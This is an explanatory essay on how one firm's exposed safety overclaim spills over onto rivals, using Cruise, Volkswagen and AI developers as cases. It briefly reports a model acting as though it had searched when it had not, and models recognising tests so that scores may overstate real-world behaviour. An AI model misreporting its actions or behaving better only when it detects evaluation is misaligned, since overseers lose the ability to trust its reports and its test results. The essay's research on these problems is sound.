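# How one developer's overclaiming affects trust in other developers' safety claims

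## What is overclaiming, and why are safety claims taken on trust?

An overclaim is a public or official statement about a product's ability, safety or danger that goes beyond the maker's evidence. A company caught overclaiming may lose permits, customers or credibility. Its competitors may suffer too, even if their own claims were accurate, because regulators, journalists and the public often cannot tell an accurate claim from an inflated one. The problem can arise with any new technology that is hard for outsiders to check, such as self-driving cars, medicine and artificial intelligence.

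Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is one example. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and the department learned of it only from another agency. Cruise told reporters that it had shown the full video from the start. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Shepardson of Reuters reported that in November more than two dozen unions urged federal regulators to investigate the whole driverless industry, including Waymo and Zoox, which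 had no part in the crash.

Waymo and Zoox were bystander firms, meaning they were in the same field but did not make the false claim. A spillover is a change in how outsiders treat a bystander because of what they have learned about another firm. When the bystander gains from its rival's disgrace, this is called a contrast effect.

### What developers overclaim, and how

A capability claim is a statement about what a system can do. For example, Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the tool was 53 percent accurate in independent testing on general-purpose text, and that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing.

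A safety claim is a statement that a system's risks are low, known or under control. Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' records, told hospitals that its "severe hallucination rate" was below one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading output. The Texas attorney general called the company's figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces settled without paying a penalty, and Healthcare Dive reported that the company still maintains the rate is right. A hospital would have struggled to check the rate itself. If a tester reads *n* summaries and finds no severe errors, the usual 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*, so supporting "one in 100,000" takes about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. Pieces had an AI system flag suspicious summaries for physicians to review, so its count would leave out any error the system missed.

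The remaining kind is a warning, a developer's statement that its own or similar technology is dangerous. A warning can also be an overclaim, since it advertises how powerful the product is. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic described its model Mythos as so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it was too dangerous to release, and limited access to a small group of technology companies. A month later, *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (Reuters, 2026) quoted some security practitioners who thought the alarm overblown and others who had used the model and found it substantially better at the job. The warning is therefore contested, but not a proven overclaim. Warnings are unusually hard to prove false. When OpenAI completed the staged release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, it reported "no strong evidence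 of misuse so far". This could mean that the danger had been small, that the caution had worked, or that nobody had noticed the misuse. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

Outsiders may care as much about how a statement came to be wrong as about its subject. A liar knows the statement is false. Selective disclosure creates a false belief without a false statement, and *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) divides it into passively omitting relevant facts and actively using true statements to mislead. Ambiguous naming is similar but milder. Tesla sells features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", which the company says require active driver supervision (Fortune, 2024). The disclaimer is accurate, but a buyer who knows only the names could reasonably expect the features to work without supervision.

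Developers can also overclaim by mistake. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write the next reply in each, and used the results to forecast how often the model would misbehave in public use. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2. If OpenAI had presented that forecast as a safety claim, it would have understated the rate by a factor of about 21 without intending to deceive anyone.

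Some real conduct is hard to classify. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated the Cruise affair, concluded that staff had not set out to mislead regulators, and blamed technical trouble, poor leadership and bad judgment, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*. Staff never mentioned the dragging aloud, preferring to let the "video speak for itself", a phrase from the investigation quoted by Fortune (2024). That sounds like selective disclosure, but in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving federal investigators a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence their work, as the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise had sent the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) the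 full video on the same day as its written report, but left the dragging out of that report and a later one.

There is little evidence on whether the public reacts differently to different falsehoods, and some of it comes from research on companies that misstate how much they use AI. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) reports an experiment with 401 people, who judged a false denial of AI use more harshly than an honest one, while a false boast made no difference to their judgments. The experiment tested claims about AI use rather than safety, so the result applies loosely at best to safety claims.

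### Why outsiders depend on the developer's word

Developers hold much of the evidence about their own safety claims. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven advantages that AI companies have over anyone who demands proof from them, including the model, the training data, internal documents, logs of real use, expertise and infrastructure. Developers also know which safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, and they leave much of this unpublished. Disclosure is not clearly improving. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), AI developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of that fall, so it does not prove that individual firms became more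 secretive.

Access to a developer's logs makes forecasts of misbehaviour more accurate, though outsiders can still learn something from public data. When Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's own recent conversations, their forecasts differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.75 on average. With WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the factor was 2.44. The public data still let them pick the better-behaved of two models 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

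Rare harms make checking harder for everyone, including developers. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in every 10 million conversations. A test of one million conversations would have about a one-in-ten chance of catching any failure, but a billion conversations in public use would produce about a hundred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem: a model can give only safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. A developer can therefore honestly report that its test found no failures and still leave the public more reassured than the test justifies.

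Another weakness of tests is that AI models can often recognise them. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its published scores will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

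Checking a safety claim properly takes access and skill that few outsiders have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When a developer gives outsiders more access, it typically does so under an individual contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues do not think publishing everything would solve this, because some details are confidential for good reason and others mean little to untrained readers.

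Developers can also change their written promises with little notice. The large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks and compared each change with the company's own account of the revision. Under a strict standard, 64 percent of the material changes were missing from that account, compared with 30 percent under a lenient standard that accepts a vague mention. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies left weakenings unannounced more often than strengthenings (70 percent against 52). A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. Still, a reader who relies on a company's announcements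 could keep trusting a promise that the company has already weakened.

### What regulators, journalists and the public can see

Regulators see the most, though mainly what companies send them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to give the EU's AI Office each update of their safety frameworks, and California requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Zhu points out that neither requires a list of what changed. Regulators see less of the systems that a company uses only internally. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), they cannot independently find out which of these systems exist or what they can do, and they may lack authority to demand the facts that would bring a company under their rules. Once they know something, regulators can force companies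 to act. The DMV took Cruise's cars off the road, the FTC ordered Workado to stop advertising its accuracy without competent and reliable evidence, and Texas made Pieces disclose how it defines and calculates any accuracy figures it advertises.

Journalists cannot force anyone to hand over information, so they rely on what a company chooses to show and what they can get from documents, insiders and independent experts. Cruise offered reporters a video that stopped before the dragging, on the condition that they not post it. The Los Angeles Times declined the offer because of that condition, according to its article *Cruise sidelines entire U.S. robotaxi fleet to focus on rebuilding ‘public trust’* (2023). Journalists' power is publicity, and they also decide whether a story is about one company or about "robotaxis".

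The public mostly sees product names, advertisements and the news. People can refuse to buy or ride, complain, or organise and pressure officials, as the unions did, but they rarely have grounds for telling one company from another. Road safety advocates had the same trouble in November 2023, after Cruise and Waymo had each published studies claiming their cars were safer than human drivers. One advocate told Axios (*How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust*, 2023) that there were "lots of claims but not a lot of evidence".

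Exposure, the moment when outsiders learn that a claim was false or misleading, can come at different times for different people. In the Cruise case, the DMV had the full video by October 13, but the public didn't learn of the dragging until October 24.

### Four conditions for blaming a spillover on an overclaim

A rival's disgrace is an easy explanation for any trouble that a company runs into afterwards. To count as harm from someone else's overclaim, a case has to meet four conditions:

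1. The claim was false or misleading.
2. Outsiders learned this.
3. They then treated a bystander firm differently.
4. The bystander's own faults do not explain the change.

The Cruise affair easily meets the conditions on falsity and exposure, but its effect on bystanders is less clear. A union letter is a request, and regulators may ignore it. On the day of the suspension, San Francisco's city attorney called for a reversal of the unlimited expansion of driverless cars, but *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes this as reiterating an earlier call. The city's fire chief had already complained that both Waymo's and Cruise's cars got in the way of emergency crews, and NHTSA had been looking into Zoox since March over a different matter. Axios reported that other companies were continuing to expand and generally treating Cruise's troubles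 as self-inflicted.

An accident and a false statement about it are separate events, but the public often learns of them together. The DMV suspended Cruise on one ground for how its car had behaved and on another for what the company had failed to disclose. People had known about the crash for three weeks, but on October 24 they learned of both the dragging, which made the accident seem worse, and the omission. Someone who distrusted Waymo the next morning might have been reacting to either. Alain Kornhauser, who heads Princeton's autonomous vehicle engineering program, told the Los Angeles Times that engineers could fix the dragging problem, but that covering up does long-term damage to public acceptance. He may well be right, but the Cruise episode alone cannot settle it. Better evidence would come from false claims without an accident, or from accidents that a company reported honestly.

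### Overclaims that nobody exposes

An overclaim that stays hidden causes no spillover of this kind, but it still does harm. Customers trust the product more than they should, and some will use it where it is not safe enough. The overclaim also puts pressure on honest competitors, through what Brundage and colleagues describe as adverse selection. A responsible developer pays for testing and safeguards, while a less cautious one makes a similar claim at lower cost. If buyers cannot tell the two claims apart, the careful firm gets no reward for its extra spending. It can accept that, cut the spending, or exaggerate its own claims to sound at least as safe as its rival.

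Vague measures make the last option easier. Pieces said in its own defence that the industry has no standard for classifying the risk of hallucinations in clinical summaries. If so, a competitor with a stricter definition of "severe" would publish a worse number for an equally good product, and would have a reason to loosen its definition. This can happen without anyone lying. Research on spillover starts when an overclaim is exposed, so it leaves out this harm.

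## Why would one firm's false claim change beliefs about another?

For an outsider who cannot check a firm's claim, the obvious substitute is to judge it by how similar firms have behaved. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how much trouble this can cause. Only the owner of a car knows whether it is a bad one, or "lemon", so good cars and lemons have to sell at the same price.

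In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should sell. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of cars with quality above 0.75 stop selling, and the average remaining car is worth only 0.56 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

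In Akerlof's used-car market, a seller who offers better cars raises average quality, but most of the benefit goes to other sellers, who also bear most of the harm when someone passes off lemons as good cars. Akerlof therefore includes in the cost of dishonesty both the cheated buyers' losses and the honest business that liars drive away. But buyers in his market already know the average quality, so catching one dishonest seller would teach them nothing about the rest. One firm's false claim can change beliefs about another only if outsiders are still learning what the group is like.

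### How firms come to share a reputation

Economist Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993; journal article 1996) models how people learn about strangers when they know only part of each stranger's past. Some strangers are always honest, some always cheat, and opportunists cheat when they benefit from it. A clean record could belong to an honest person or to a cheat whom nobody has caught, so people also consider how the stranger's group has behaved. The group's past matters only because people can't see everyone's conduct perfectly, but they must see some of it, or no member would have a reason to protect the group's name.

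The opportunist's choice comes down to a short inequality. Let *G* be the gain from cheating now, *x* the chance that the next partner finds out, *R* the extra reward for being trusted, and *δ* the weight that the opportunist puts on the next period compared with this one. In the simplest version of the model, honesty pays if

*G* < *δ* × *x* × *R*.

With *δ* = 0.9, *x* = 0.5 and *R* = 10, an opportunist will stay honest unless the gain from cheating is more than 4.5. If people distrust the whole group, including members with clean records, a clean record brings no extra reward, so *R* falls to zero and any gain makes cheating worthwhile. Whether an opportunist is honest can therefore depend on whether people trust the group.

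Tirole shows that one bad episode can push a group from the first state into the second permanently. Suppose every member cheats once, during a brief temptation. Newcomers who have never cheated then join, but strangers can't tell that they are new and suspect them too. If the suspicion lasts long enough, newcomers gain too little from being honest, so they cheat, and the next generation is suspected as well. Tirole calls this the "original sin" of the elders. He had corrupt officials and workers inside a firm in mind, so applying the model to competing companies is an analogy. He also presents the permanent damage as an example, without a general proof. Still, the model adds to Akerlof's account the possibility that one firm's exposure weakens its competitors' reasons to stay honest, as well as their reputations.

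Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett applied similar reasoning to whole industries in *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem* (2002). A commons is a resource that many people use and nobody controls, such as a fishery. According to *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008), a study of accidents in the chemical industry, firms share a reputation commons when observers can't judge them separately, so one firm's actions affect how observers judge another. A firm that exaggerates keeps the extra sales, but its competitors bear part of the lost trust. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the founding chairman of the American nuclear operators' safety institute said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

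It is less clear whether an industry's reputation depends on its average member or its worst one. Tirole defines collective reputation as reflecting members' average past behaviour. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, a case study of European chlorine producers, argues that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, which depends on whoever contributes least. If that is right, the careful companies in an industry cannot make up for a careless one.

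King, Lenox and Barnett also described a second route, which doesn't require anyone to change their opinion of the bystander. Officials may treat firms alike because one rule is easier to apply than many individual ones. Barnett and King give the example of American water-pollution regulation, which often follows categories set for each industry, and add that common policies leave less room for corruption. Sometimes officials treat firms alike because they can't identify the guilty ones. The US government could not work out which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the Superfund clean-up.

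The two routes need different remedies. A firm that proves its honesty can regain a regulator's confidence, but it must still follow any rule that applies to all firms.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the first route works. A regulator is dealing with a new industry and does not know what its standards are like. It thinks the industry is equally likely to be strict, with 90 percent of claims honest, or lax, with 50 percent honest. "Honest" here means that the maker's evidence supports the claim. Firm B makes a safety claim that the regulator cannot check. The chance that it is honest is halfway between 90 and 50 percent:

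0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

Now the regulator learns that a claim by firm A was false. Suppose there are 200 such industries, 100 strict and 100 lax, each with a firm A and a firm B. Firm A's claim is false in 10 of the strict industries and 50 of the lax ones. Of these 60 industries, 50 are lax, so the chance that the regulator is facing a lax industry rises from 50 to 83 percent. Firm B is honest in 9 of the 10 strict industries and 25 of the 50 lax ones, or 34 of the 60. The chance that B is honest therefore falls by 13 points, from 70 to 57 percent, even though the regulator has no direct evidence about B.

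Trust in B rises less when A's claim is verified than it falls when A's claim is found to be false. Firm A's claim is honest in 140 of the 200 industries, 90 strict and 50 lax. Firm B is also honest in 106 of those 140, 81 strict and 25 lax. Verifying A's claim therefore raises the belief that B is honest from 70 percent to only about 76 percent.

Next, an auditor tests B's own claim. The test passes 95 percent of honest claims and 20 percent of false ones. Without a scandal, 140 of the 200 firms called B are honest and 60 are not. The test passes 133 of the honest firms and 12 of the dishonest ones, so 92 percent of the firms that pass are honest. After a scandal, 34 firms are honest and 26 are not. On average, 32.3 of the honest firms and 5.2 of the dishonest ones pass, so 86 percent of the firms that pass are honest. The audit reduces the scandal's damage to trust in B from 13 percentage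 points to 6.

| What the regulator knows about A | Chance that the industry is lax | Belief in B | Belief in B after B passes the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 70% | 92% |
| A's claim was false | 83% | 57% | 86% |
| A's claim was honest | 36% | 76% | 94% |

All of this spillover comes from the regulator's uncertainty about how strict the industry is. If the regulator already knew the industry was strict, its confidence in B's claim would be 90 percent both before and after A's exposure, and if it knew the industry was lax, its confidence would stay at 50 percent. Likewise, if it knew that exactly 70 percent of the industry's claims were honest, it would already expect 30 percent to be false, so a false claim by A would leave its confidence in B's claim at 70 percent.

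Let *m* be the rate of honest claims that the regulator expects, and *v* the variance of that rate, which measures how unsure the regulator is about it. Exposing A lowers belief in B by *v*/(1 − *m*), and verifying A raises it by *v*/*m*. In the example, the two possible rates each lie 0.2 from the average of 0.7, so *v* is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. Belief in B therefore falls by 0.04/0.3, about 13 percentage points, if A is exposed, and rises by 0.04/0.7, about 6 points, if A is verified. If the regulator already knows the rate, *v* is zero, and neither exposing nor verifying A changes belief in B.

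A modest change in belief can still produce a large change in treatment. Suppose the regulator accepts a claim without further evidence if it thinks the claim is at least 60 percent likely to be honest. The scandal lowers its estimate for B's claim from 70 to 57 percent, so B now has to pay for tests, wait for approval, or do without a permit. If the threshold were 50 percent, the regulator would still accept B's claim without further evidence. Two regulators could therefore draw the same conclusion from a scandal but treat uninvolved firms quite differently.

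### When bystanders suffer and when they gain

Spillover should be strongest among similar firms. The example assumes that A and B are certain to share the same standards. If there is only an even chance that they do, and B's standards are otherwise unrelated to A's, belief in B falls half as far, to 63 percent. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, point out that firms in an industry tend to use similar resources, technologies and management practices, so observers take one firm's conduct as typical of the rest. They cite the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, after which consumers wondered whether other oil companies could have a similar accident. The spill was an accident, but the same reasoning applies to a false claim if its cause is something that competitors may share, such as pressure to launch early.

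People may judge firms as a group on some matters and individually on others. *Changes in the Salience of Collective Reputations* (2025) describes how people who hold a stereotype of a group judge its members alike on attributes that are hard to observe. In San Francisco, anyone could see a robotaxi blocking the street, but few could see how its maker reported crashes. On that account, a scandal over crash reporting should reduce trust in other robotaxi makers more than a scandal over blocked streets would.

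Spillover is worse in an unfamiliar field because outsiders know little about its usual standards, which makes *v* in the formula large. A long public record reduces *v*. If the regulator had checked ten firms and found nine honest claims and one false one, it would be about 98 percent sure that the industry was strict and would give the next firm's claim an 89 percent chance of being honest. The false claim would still count against the industry, but the nine honest ones would far outweigh it. In a field with only three or four developers, a regulator cannot collect that much evidence.

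A firm's own record also protects it, because it gives outsiders a reason to ignore the rest of the industry. Suppose a firm's honesty is a lasting trait, and B has passed the audit three times, with independent errors each time. Belief in B would then be 99.3 percent after A's exposure and 99.6 percent without it. Outsiders know different parts of that record, so one scandal can change a newspaper reader's opinion of B but barely change a well-informed regulator's.

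In this model, A's exposure can hurt B or have no effect on it, but can never help it. A contrast effect, in which B gains from A's exposure, must come from something the model leaves out, and the simplest candidate is competition for customers. Suppose A and B have 100 customers each, and 60 leave A after the scandal. Half of them give up on the product and the other half switch to B. If 10 of B's original customers also lose faith and leave, B ends up with 120 customers, a fifth more than before, even though people trust it less. The contrast effect should outweigh spillover when customers need the product and have few other suppliers, and spillover should outweigh contrast when customers can easily do without the product.

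Belief in B can also rise. If two firms make contradictory claims about the same component and one of them must be wrong, proving A wrong proves B right. The effect is weaker when B is only visibly different from A, perhaps because it rejected A's practice before anyone was caught using it. Yue and Ingram note that comparison with a worse competitor can easily improve a firm's reputation, but does little good once observers think every firm in the industry is dirty. They cite research on American breweries, in which a ban on alcohol in one state increased the number of breweries in neighbouring states, but bans in too many neighbouring states reduced it. The bans had nothing to do with false claims, but they suggest that a competitor's trouble can help a firm until outsiders begin to doubt the whole industry.

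### Why trust falls faster than it rises

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He asked students how imaginary news reports about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers, and bad news changed their trust more than good news did. He gave several reasons. Bad events are specific and easy to notice, while safe operation usually means that nothing happens. People also give bad events more weight and find sources of bad news more believable. Distrust then persists because people who avoid an industry miss experiences that might change their minds, and they interpret new evidence in light of their suspicion.

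The worked example produces a similar imbalance without any psychological assumptions. Exposing A's claim as false lowers the regulator's belief in B by 13 points, while verifying A's claim raises it by only 6. The regulator expected 70 percent of claims to be honest, so a false claim is more surprising and changes its beliefs more than an honest one does. Trust recovers slowly for the same reason. After one exposure, verifying one other firm's claim brings belief in B back to 61 percent, a second brings it to 66, and a third brings it above the original 70.

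In Tirole's model, one period of widespread cheating can permanently ruin a group's reputation, but one period of strict enforcement has no lasting effect, because opportunists go back to cheating as soon as it ends.

Surprise cannot account for everything Slovic described, because good news is sometimes more surprising than bad. Suppose the regulator already distrusts an industry and thinks either 50 percent or 10 percent of its claims are honest, so that belief in B starts at 30 percent. An exposure then lowers that belief by only 6 points, while a verified claim raises it by 13. If trust depended on surprise alone, good news should move people more than bad news in industries with terrible reputations, but if people give more weight to bad news in general, bad news should move them more in every industry.

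*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) comes close to testing this. In its two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, people's responses depended both on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry. The type of news therefore cannot fully explain their responses. But the effect of prior trust does not show that the imbalance between good and bad news reverses in a distrusted industry. Such a reversal would distinguish surprise from a general sensitivity to bad news.

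Slovic's point about visibility would add to the imbalance in either case. Journalists report a false claim when someone exposes it, but hardly anyone reports that a company's claim has held up for another month. A careful reader would treat the lack of exposures as mild good news, provided somebody was checking. A reader who notices only the exposures will trust the industry too little.

### Is it reasonable to doubt the bystander?

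In the worked example, the regulator did not know the industry's standards, and A's false claim was evidence about them. That evidence also applies to B because B belongs to the same industry, even though companies caught in a competitor's scandal often protest that they are a different company. A regulator that still put the chance that B was honest at 70 percent would be ignoring relevant information. Of the 60 firms called B whose industries had a scandal, 34 were honest, so 57 percent is right on average.

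But people can easily lose more trust in B than the evidence justifies. Someone who reads two articles about A's false claim and treats them as two separate false claims will believe B with 52 percent confidence when the right figure is 57. Yue and Ingram cite psychological research in which extreme acts by a few members disproportionately affect people's impression of a group, because such acts come to mind easily. It would be a clear sign of a mistake if trust in B fell when the industry's standards were already well known, or did not recover after B passed a good audit.

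Bystander firms sometimes come under pressure for reasons other than doubts about their honesty. Barnett and King describe protests against Starbucks and Nike over working conditions at their suppliers, even though conditions were no worse than at their rivals' suppliers and in some cases were better. According to Yue and Ingram, activists may target responsible firms because they are more likely to give in. Being targeted is therefore weak evidence that a firm has done anything wrong.

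Even a correct inference can be unfair. The 34 honest firms each lost 13 points of trust because of what another company did, while the regulator still gave the 26 dishonest ones a 57 percent chance of being honest. Akerlof described the same problem in hiring, where an employer who cannot judge applicants individually may refuse to hire members of a minority group, using race as a proxy for things like the quality of their schooling. He argued that this could maximise profits even if the employer was not prejudiced. The qualified applicant still loses the job, and others in the group have less reason to train because employers won't reward them individually for it. An honest company can also complain of being judged by its group, though it has a much weaker claim to sympathy than people facing discrimination.

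In Tirole's model, when people distrust a whole group, they remove the reward that could have kept its opportunists honest. The opportunists then stop being honest, and the distrust becomes accurate. If regulators treat every AI developer as a probable exaggerator whatever its record, they should expect more exaggeration.

Shared reputations may sometimes raise standards instead of lowering them. Fleckinger (2024) models a market in which inspections identify some of the good products and buyers judge the rest by the producer's group. In that model, the more efficient producers work harder on quality because others in the group free-ride, and average quality can be higher than if each producer had only its own reputation. But the groups tend to break up unless their members compensate one another, so a careful firm that isn't compensated for raising the group's reputation still has good reason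 to want its own.

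## How large is the damage to other firms where it has been measured?

The closest measurement of how much a company's false claim harms its competitors comes from the car industry. On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of putting a "defeat device" in about 500,000 diesel cars. The device was software that kept emissions low during official tests and let them rise on the road. Volkswagen publicly admitted the deception two days later. Unlike the Cruise case, this one involved deception without an accident. Because Volkswagen deceived regulators about a health hazard, the case resembles a false safety claim more closely than an industrial accident or a product recall would.

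### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) studied what happened in the United States to BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, the German makes outside the Volkswagen group. Nobody was accusing them of cheating at the time, and a BMW had passed the road tests that led to Volkswagen's exposure.

The simplest comparison is between the three German makes and non-German makes, because sales of both groups had grown at similar rates before the scandal. Over the following year, the German makes' sales growth fell by 9.2 percentage points relative to the non-German makes. Excluding diesel cars, the drop was 8.4 points, so buyers turning away from diesel cannot explain most of it.

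But this comparison mixes up two effects. When Volkswagen loses customers, some of them buy a BMW, which raises BMW's sales even if the scandal has hurt its reputation. Others buy a Ford, so Ford is not a clean benchmark either. To separate the effects, Bachmann and colleagues needed to know where Volkswagen's customers were likely to go. They used a survey in which people who had just bought a new car named the other car they had most seriously considered. They combined those answers with data on sales, prices, weight, power and fuel economy to estimate a model of how households choose between cars. The model let a car's appeal change after the scandal if it was a Volkswagen, was another German make, or ran on diesel.

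The model measures appeal in abstract units, which the paper converts into dollars. Adding $10,000 to a car's price lowers its appeal by 1.59 units on average. After the scandal, the other German makes lost 0.327 units, and 0.327 ÷ 1.59 × $10,000 is $2,057. Buyers therefore behaved as if each of these cars were worth $2,057 less to them. The same calculation for Volkswagen's own cars gives $3,057, so the other German makes lost about two-thirds as much per car as Volkswagen did. The appeal of diesel hardly changed.

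The authors then applied these changes one at a time to the pre-scandal car market of 2014 to see how each would affect sales of the three makes.

| Change added to the 2014 market | Cars sold by BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart | Percent | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers think less of other German makes | −244,607 | −34.6% | −$11.2 billion |
| Buyers leave Volkswagen | +77,342 | +11.0% | +$3.4 billion |
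| Buyers change their view of diesel | +1,300 | +0.2% | +$0.1 billion |
| All three together | −165,965 | −23.5% | −$7.7 billion |

The study's headline figure, in the first row of the table, is a 34.6 percent fall in annual sales. This is an estimate of what the three makes would have lost if their reputation had suffered and they had gained no customers from Volkswagen, not a fall that anyone observed.

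The 2017 version of *Firms and Collective Reputation* gave a smaller estimate of the damage, about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion, which one of its authors repeated in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. The 105,000 is a total after gains offset some of the losses, so it corresponds to the 165,965 in the bottom row, not the 244,607 in the top one. On that comparison, the estimate grew by more than half between versions. The 2017 version also attributed part of the losses to a move away from diesel, which makes almost no difference in the later version. The exact percentages evidently depend a good deal on how the analysis is set up.

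The 34.6 percent is a rough figure for other reasons too. The simple comparison shows growth about 9 points lower, while the model's estimate of the net loss is 23.5 percent. They measure slightly different things, because the model compares 2016 with the years before 2015 and adjusts for differences between the cars, but the gap is still large. A rough 95 percent interval around the $2,057 runs from a loss of about $4,200 per car to a gain of about $100, so the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. It is significant when the analysis uses each car's median version instead of its most basic one. The simple comparison has a smaller reported margin of error, but that margin is probably too narrow because the comparison includes only three affected makes.

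The model also uses only one year of data from after the scandal. If BMW and Mercedes-Benz had a bad 2016 for some unrelated reason, such as an ageing range of cars, the model would count that as spillover. So there is fairly good evidence that the other German makes suffered, but only weak evidence of how much.

### Did buyers suspect BMW of cheating?

Bachmann and colleagues do not think BMW lost trust the way firm B did in the worked example with the regulator, where A's lie made it more likely that B was lying too. Google searches for "Volkswagen" soared after the EPA's announcement, while searches for "BMW" and "Mercedes" stayed within their normal range. On Twitter, the share of negative posts about Volkswagen went from 3 points below its August level to 26 points above it. The share of negative posts about the other German makes barely changed, but the share of positive posts fell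 by 3.5 points, from about 12 percent.

The researchers conclude that the scandal damaged the reputation of "German engineering", which all the carmakers had used in their advertising. A 2014 Volkswagen commercial claimed that "everyone knows that the best cars in the world come from Germany." If they are right, people thought a little less of German cars in general without believing that BMW had faked its emissions tests.

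This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Someone can suspect BMW without searching for it or posting about it, and most people who post about cars are not about to buy one. Some suspicion would also have been reasonable. Mercedes-Benz faced accusations of manipulating emissions in 2017, and German authorities raided BMW's offices in 2018. The BMW case involved only about 11,000 cars, none in the United States, and the company blamed a mistake. The accusations and the raids came too late to affect the sales in the study.

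If the paper is right that buyers did not suspect BMW, the 34.6 percent mostly reflects how much American buyers had been willing to pay for a national label. Companies that share a technology but no such label might then lose less when one of them lies. If buyers did suspect BMW, the result applies more directly to companies whose safety claims outsiders cannot check.

### Who gained from Volkswagen's disgrace?

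Most people who decided against a Volkswagen still needed a car. According to the model, the fall in Volkswagen's own appeal raised sales of Japanese, Korean, American and other non-German makes by 0.6 to 0.7 percent. This contrast effect is small because the customers spread out over so many competitors. The estimate leaves out buyers who switched from BMW or Mercedes-Benz to a non-German make, so the full gain was probably somewhat larger. The higher sales do not show that anyone trusted Ford or Toyota more.

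Relative to their size, the other German makes attracted far more of Volkswagen's customers, since their cars were the closest substitutes. But they also lost far more from the damage to their shared reputation. That loss was about three times as large as the gain, perhaps because buyers who no longer wanted a German car had plenty of others to choose from.

The damage from the same scandal looks worse when measured by share prices. *Caught red-handed* examined 33 companies in the American car industry and estimated that American firms lost about $6.44 billion in market value. Since sales rose, investors were probably worried about something else. They may have expected tougher emissions tests for everyone. The 33 companies also included suppliers, which can lose money without losing anybody's trust, because they sell fewer parts if Volkswagen sells fewer cars. Jacobs and Singhal (2020),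 in *Shareholder Value Effects of the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal on the Automotive Ecosystem*, found that companies selling parts and materials directly to Volkswagen for its cars lost 2.69 percent of their value on average in the week after the scandal.

All studies of the Volkswagen affair are also limited because it happened only once. Every carmaker's shares reacted in the same few days, so the scandal's effect is hard to separate from that of other industry news that week. Comparing many events helps average out such coincidences.

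### Ninety-two chemical accidents

Barnett and King argue that firms share a reputation commons, and they tested the idea on accidents in the American chemical industry between 1980 and 2000. They searched newspapers and wire services for fires, explosions and leaks, and kept 92 accidents that had killed or injured someone and did not coincide with other important news about the company. Their whole sample contained 735 firms with chemical operations. For each firm, they used the previous year's prices to estimate how its shares normally moved with the stock market, then measured how far the shares departed from that pattern in the five days after an accident at another firm.

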